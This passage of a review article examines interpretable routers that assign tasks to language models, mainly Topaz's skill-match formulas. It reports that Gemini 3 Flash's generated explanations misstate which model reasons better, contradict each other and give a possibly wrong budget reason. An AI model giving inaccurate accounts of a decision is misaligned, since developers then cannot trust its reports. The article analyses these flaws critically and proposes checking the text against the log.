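*Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the first stage readable, with a router that counts 128 text patterns, such as digits, capital letters and short lines. The request "Add 17 and 8." contains three digits, and anyone can check the count. The router's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 76.43 per cent, against 76.41 per cent for the best of the embeddings tested. The router takes about 2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

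But a large collection of decision trees turns the counts into a choice, and that step is hard to follow. The patterns also differ between benchmarks, so the router may partly be identifying which benchmark a question came from. An operator can verify that a request has three digits and still not understand why that favours one model. Routesplain has the opposite weakness, since its concepts are meaningful but their scores are hard to verify.

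### How Topaz scores the models

Topaz assigns models to the steps of a workflow. Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, demonstrate it on a customer support system with six tasks, including classifying tickets, diagnosing technical faults and calculating refunds. Topaz chooses a model for each task based on the task's description, so easy and hard faults go to the same model.

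The calculation uses eight skills, such as logical reasoning, tool use and writing. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, estimates how much each of ten public benchmarks tests each skill. For example, it divided a benchmark of software repairs into 40 per cent logical reasoning, 30 per cent code and 30 per cent tool use. Each model's benchmark results are divided by the best model's results. A model's score for a skill, C, is the average of these adjusted results, weighted by the percentages for that skill.

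Gemini 3 Flash also estimates each task's difficulty k and divides its requirements among the skills. If R is the share for one skill, the match between a model and a task is

Match = Σ min(1, 0.2 · C / (k · R)) · R

The sum runs over the skills the task needs. The minimum means that a model gets no credit for exceeding a requirement. Topaz then weighs the match against the cost:

Score = q · (1 − b) · Match − b · (1 − q) · Cost

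Here q is the importance of quality for the task, b is the developer's overall sensitivity to cost, and Cost runs from 0 for the cheapest model to 1 for the most expensive. Neither bracket can fall below 0.01. The model with the highest score gets the task.

For technical diagnosis, k is 0.95 and q is 1. The table shows the match for the two best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, calculated from the paper's figures.

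| Skill | Share of the task (R) | Claude's skill score | Gemini's skill score | Claude's contribution | Gemini's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.40 | 0.966 | 0.988 | 0.203 | 0.208 |
| Tool use | 0.30 | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.208 | 0.201 |
| Summarising | 0.20 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Following instructions | 0.10 | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Match | | | | 0.711 | 0.709 |

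If the developer ignores cost (b = 0), Claude wins by less than 0.003, and only because of tool use. At b = 0.5, Gemini wins because it is cheaper.

Readers can inspect every number here, which is an advantage over a black-box classifier, and they can also see how fragile the result is. Okamoto and colleagues chose the factor of 0.2 by hand, after trying several values, because it separated the models well. With 0.3, another value they tried, Gemini's match would be 0.912 and Claude's 0.905, so Gemini would win even with cost ignored.

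Topaz's skill names need the same caution as Routesplain's concepts. Its writing scores come entirely from two leaderboards on one website, Arena.ai, where people vote for the better of two answers. Both leaderboards use Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and Topaz divides each rating by the highest one. A model rated 200 points below the leader's 1,481 would lose about three votes in four against the leader but still score 0.86. This helps explain why the five models score between 0.85 and 1.00 for writing but between 0.43 and 0.99 for code. If a developer reads that a cheap model writes almost as well as an expensive one, the similarity is partly an effect of the scale.

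### From the log to the text

After choosing, Topaz gives Gemini 3 Flash a log of the developer's settings, every model's match and cost figures, and the final choices. Gemini 3 Flash uses this log to write a three- or four-sentence explanation. Okamoto and colleagues argue that these explanations "reflect actual decision logic rather than post-hoc rationalization" because they come from the real figures.

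The figures determined the choice, but a language model can still misreport them. For technical diagnosis at b = 0, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that Topaz chose Claude for its "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities". The part about tool use is right, but Gemini 3 Pro has the higher score for logical reasoning. The explanation at b = 0.5 was that Gemini 3 Pro offered "the strongest alignment with critical skills like logical reasoning". The skill scores are the same at both settings, so the two explanations contradict each other about which model reasons better.

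The prompt probably encourages such mistakes. It tells Gemini 3 Flash to name the relevant skills and describe how the chosen model excels at them. However, the log that Okamoto and colleagues describe contains each model's total match but not each skill's contribution. The prompt also forbids formulas, variables and raw numbers, so a developer who reads only the text can't see that Claude won by less than 0.003, which may be the most useful fact about the decision.

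Another explanation is true but doesn't account for the choice. At b = 0, according to the text, Topaz gave ticket classification to Gemini 3 Pro because that model fully satisfied the required skills. The other four models also satisfied them fully, each with a match of 1.00, so a tie-breaking rule decided the choice. The part of the explanation that the paper prints doesn't mention this rule.

Topaz can also work to a fixed budget, choosing the combination of models with the best total match within it. With $50 for 1,000 runs of the workflow, it chose Gemini 3 Pro for technical diagnosis, and the explanation was that Claude would have exceeded the budget. At the paper's prices and token estimates, using Claude for that task would have brought the total to about $48.50, so either the calculation used other estimates or the stated reason is wrong. With $100, Topaz chose Claude, which costs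 $12.50 more per 1,000 runs for that gain of less than 0.003 in the match. The text presents this as peak performance for a critical step.

Topaz does not check the finished text against the log. A short program could do this, or could write the explanation itself by listing the skills on which the chosen model gained or lost most against the runner-up. For technical diagnosis, it would list a gain of 0.007 for tool use and a loss of 0.005 for logical reasoning. HuggingGPT also gave its reasons after choosing, but it kept no record of a calculation to check them against.

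Okamoto and colleagues report evidence from only one customer support workflow and no evaluation with developers, so it is unknown whether the explanations help anyone notice a bad assignment or choose better settings.

### Compared with a rationale written first

| | Routesplain | Topaz | Rationale written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the explanation is bound to | The concept scores fix the choice, but the origin of the scores is hidden | The logged figures fix the choice, but nothing ties the text to them | The model may follow the text or choose on other grounds |
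| Whether editing it changes the choice | Often, if someone edits an influential concept score | Not if someone edits the text, but changing a setting can | Sometimes, depending on the model and the edit |
| Cost of each decision | About 10 milliseconds, almost all for the embedding | Simple arithmetic for each task in the workflow, plus a language model's short text | Often hundreds of written tokens |
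| Requests outside its vocabulary | Forced into the existing concepts | Divided among the eight skills | Can be described in words |

Routesplain's main advantage is that its explanation can't diverge from its choice at the second stage. With a written rationale, an operator has to test whether the two match, and training can change the result, as it did in the household-game experiment. Topaz gives developers a similar guarantee, but only for the log. Someone who wants to change Topaz's choice has to adjust q, b or a skill score, and can then recalculate the result exactly.

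Routesplain takes much less compute to run than SCOPE because it generates no text, while SCOPE writes an analysis for every candidate. But each new model has to answer Routesplain's training examples before it can join the pool, and retraining then takes about a minute. To add a model, Topaz needs only its published benchmark results, and a router that reads descriptions needs only a description.

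Both designs are limited by their fixed vocabularies. Suppose a customer asks the help desk to review a contract and adds that the file must not leave the company's own servers. This requirement determines which models are acceptable, but Routesplain has no concept for it, and its scores would be much the same without the remark. Topaz's prompt requires the weights for a task to add up to 1 across the eight listed skills and "ONLY these", so a translation task would have to be described as a mixture of writing and factual knowledge. Neither router can report that something important didn't fit. A written rationale can include the server requirement, although the requirement may still not affect the router's choice.

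*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are almost never complete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list loses accuracy. It proposes letting extra information through, provided that the model is also trained to answer well when a person supplies the correct concepts. A router built this way could respond to the remark about the servers without having a concept for it, and corrections to the other concepts could still work. But its choice would again depend partly on something the explanation doesn't show the operator.

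The alternative is to add the missing concept. For Routesplain, this means labelling thousands of requests by whether the data must stay in-house, because the public benchmarks that supplied its other labels don't include this one.
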